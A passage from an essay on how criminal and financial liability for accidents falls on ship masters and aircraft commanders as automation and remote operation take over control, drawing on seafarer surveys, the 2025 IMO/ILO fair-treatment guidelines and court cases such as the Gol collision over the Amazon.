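The fullest survey of seafarers' experience of prosecution, Seafarers' Rights International's *Justice for Seafarers?* (2012), covers 3,480 seafarers of 68 nationalities. Overall, 8% had faced criminal charges, compared with almost 24% of masters. Of those charged over their professional duties, 87% said they had no lawyer.

Part of the gap between masters and others must come from age, since masters have had longer careers in which they could be charged. The survey also covered charges of every kind, including those unrelated to automation, such as charges over an oil spill or drugs hidden in the cargo. Even so, the figure supports the view that the position itself exposes masters to charges, because the master is the obvious person to arrest when a ship is involved in an offence.

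Of the seafarers who answered a question about accident inquiries, 46% said they would be reluctant to cooperate fully, and some feared incriminating themselves. This reluctance is a particular problem for automated ships because recorders may preserve what a display showed, but only the officer can explain what he or she thought it meant, and designers need that explanation to fix the display.

More recently, InterManager, the trade association for ship managers, knew of 118 cases of criminalisation, and the master was imprisoned in 63% of them, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Issue of seafarers criminalisation on top of InterManager research*. InterManager stresses that it has only begun to gather data. Its list of known cases also doesn't show how many masters had an accident without being criminalised.

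Governments responded in March 2025 with *Guidelines on Fair Treatment of Seafarers Detained in Connection with Alleged Crimes* (2025), which IMO drew up with the International Labour Organization. The guidelines apply when a State investigates or detains a foreign seafarer over an alleged crime at work. The State should check that it has enough evidence before bringing a charge, provide interpreters and access to a lawyer, and consider alternatives to custody before trial. The most important provision for command is that no seafarer, "in particular the Master", should be detained solely because of their status on board.

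Motin's prosecution is consistent with that provision. He was a foreign master in an English court, but prosecutors charged him for what he did on his own watch. The provision would protect a master who was asleep below when the ship, controlled by an officer or by software, hit something.

The guidelines are not binding, though, and Cyprus Mail's *Shipping bodies warn seafarers are paying the price for legal gaps* (2026) reports that local prosecutors and courts may not know of or apply them. The International Chamber of Shipping and the ITF have set up a forum to support detained crews. The guidelines also define a seafarer as someone who works "on board a ship", which appears to exclude a master in a remote operations centre. This gap will matter more as command moves ashore.

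### Whether liability has followed control

Reported cases can show what courts are willing to do, but not how often commanders are blamed. There are few of them, and the parties settle most large cases. Families settled most of their suits against American Airlines, and the public learned how a jury divided the fault only because the airline and its suppliers took their own dispute to court. The licence decisions that lawyers study come from pilots who chose to appeal, and nobody counts the cases a regulator drops after reviewing a pilot whom the automation misled.

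Financial liability has shifted partly towards the organisations that design and choose the automation. The Cali verdict, the 737 MAX payments and the conviction of Air France and Airbus, which is under appeal, reflect this shift, as do proposals to hold operators liable for flights without a pilot. Commanders mostly do not bear the financial burden, and have not since at least *Brouse*.

Personal penalties have fallen on people who could have taken over from the automation. The army pilot in Ohio, the crew who overflew Minneapolis and the master of the *Solong* had all left the steering to a machine, and all could have resumed it within seconds. The army pilot was not personally penalised, but the Minneapolis crew lost their licences and the *Solong*'s master was imprisoned. Treating the power to intervene as a form of control is reasonable when the person also has the information and time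 to use it. The critics' strongest cases are therefore those in which a commander could have acted but had no good reason to know it was necessary.

One prosecution comes close to testing who is liable when automation was in control. On 29 September 2006 an Embraer business jet and a Gol Boeing 737 collided over the Amazon. All 154 people on the Boeing died, while the smaller jet landed safely. Controllers had left both aircraft at 37,000 feet. The business jet's transponder, which other aircraft's collision-avoidance systems rely on, had stopped transmitting, probably because one of the jet's pilots had accidentally put it on standby. The cockpit display showed only a small, easily missed message. In 2011 a Brazilian court convicted both American pilots, who had by then gone home, for missing this warning. Brazilian courts also convicted air traffic controllers.

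No court has yet dealt with a master ashore whose ship had an accident while the link to the ship was down. The MASS Code would make that master responsible throughout, but responsibility under a safety code wouldn't by itself establish guilt. An English prosecutor would still have to prove a gross breach of duty, and a master who has lost contact with the ship has hardly any duty left to breach. The prosecutor would probably focus on the earlier decision to sail past a busy coast with a weak backup link.
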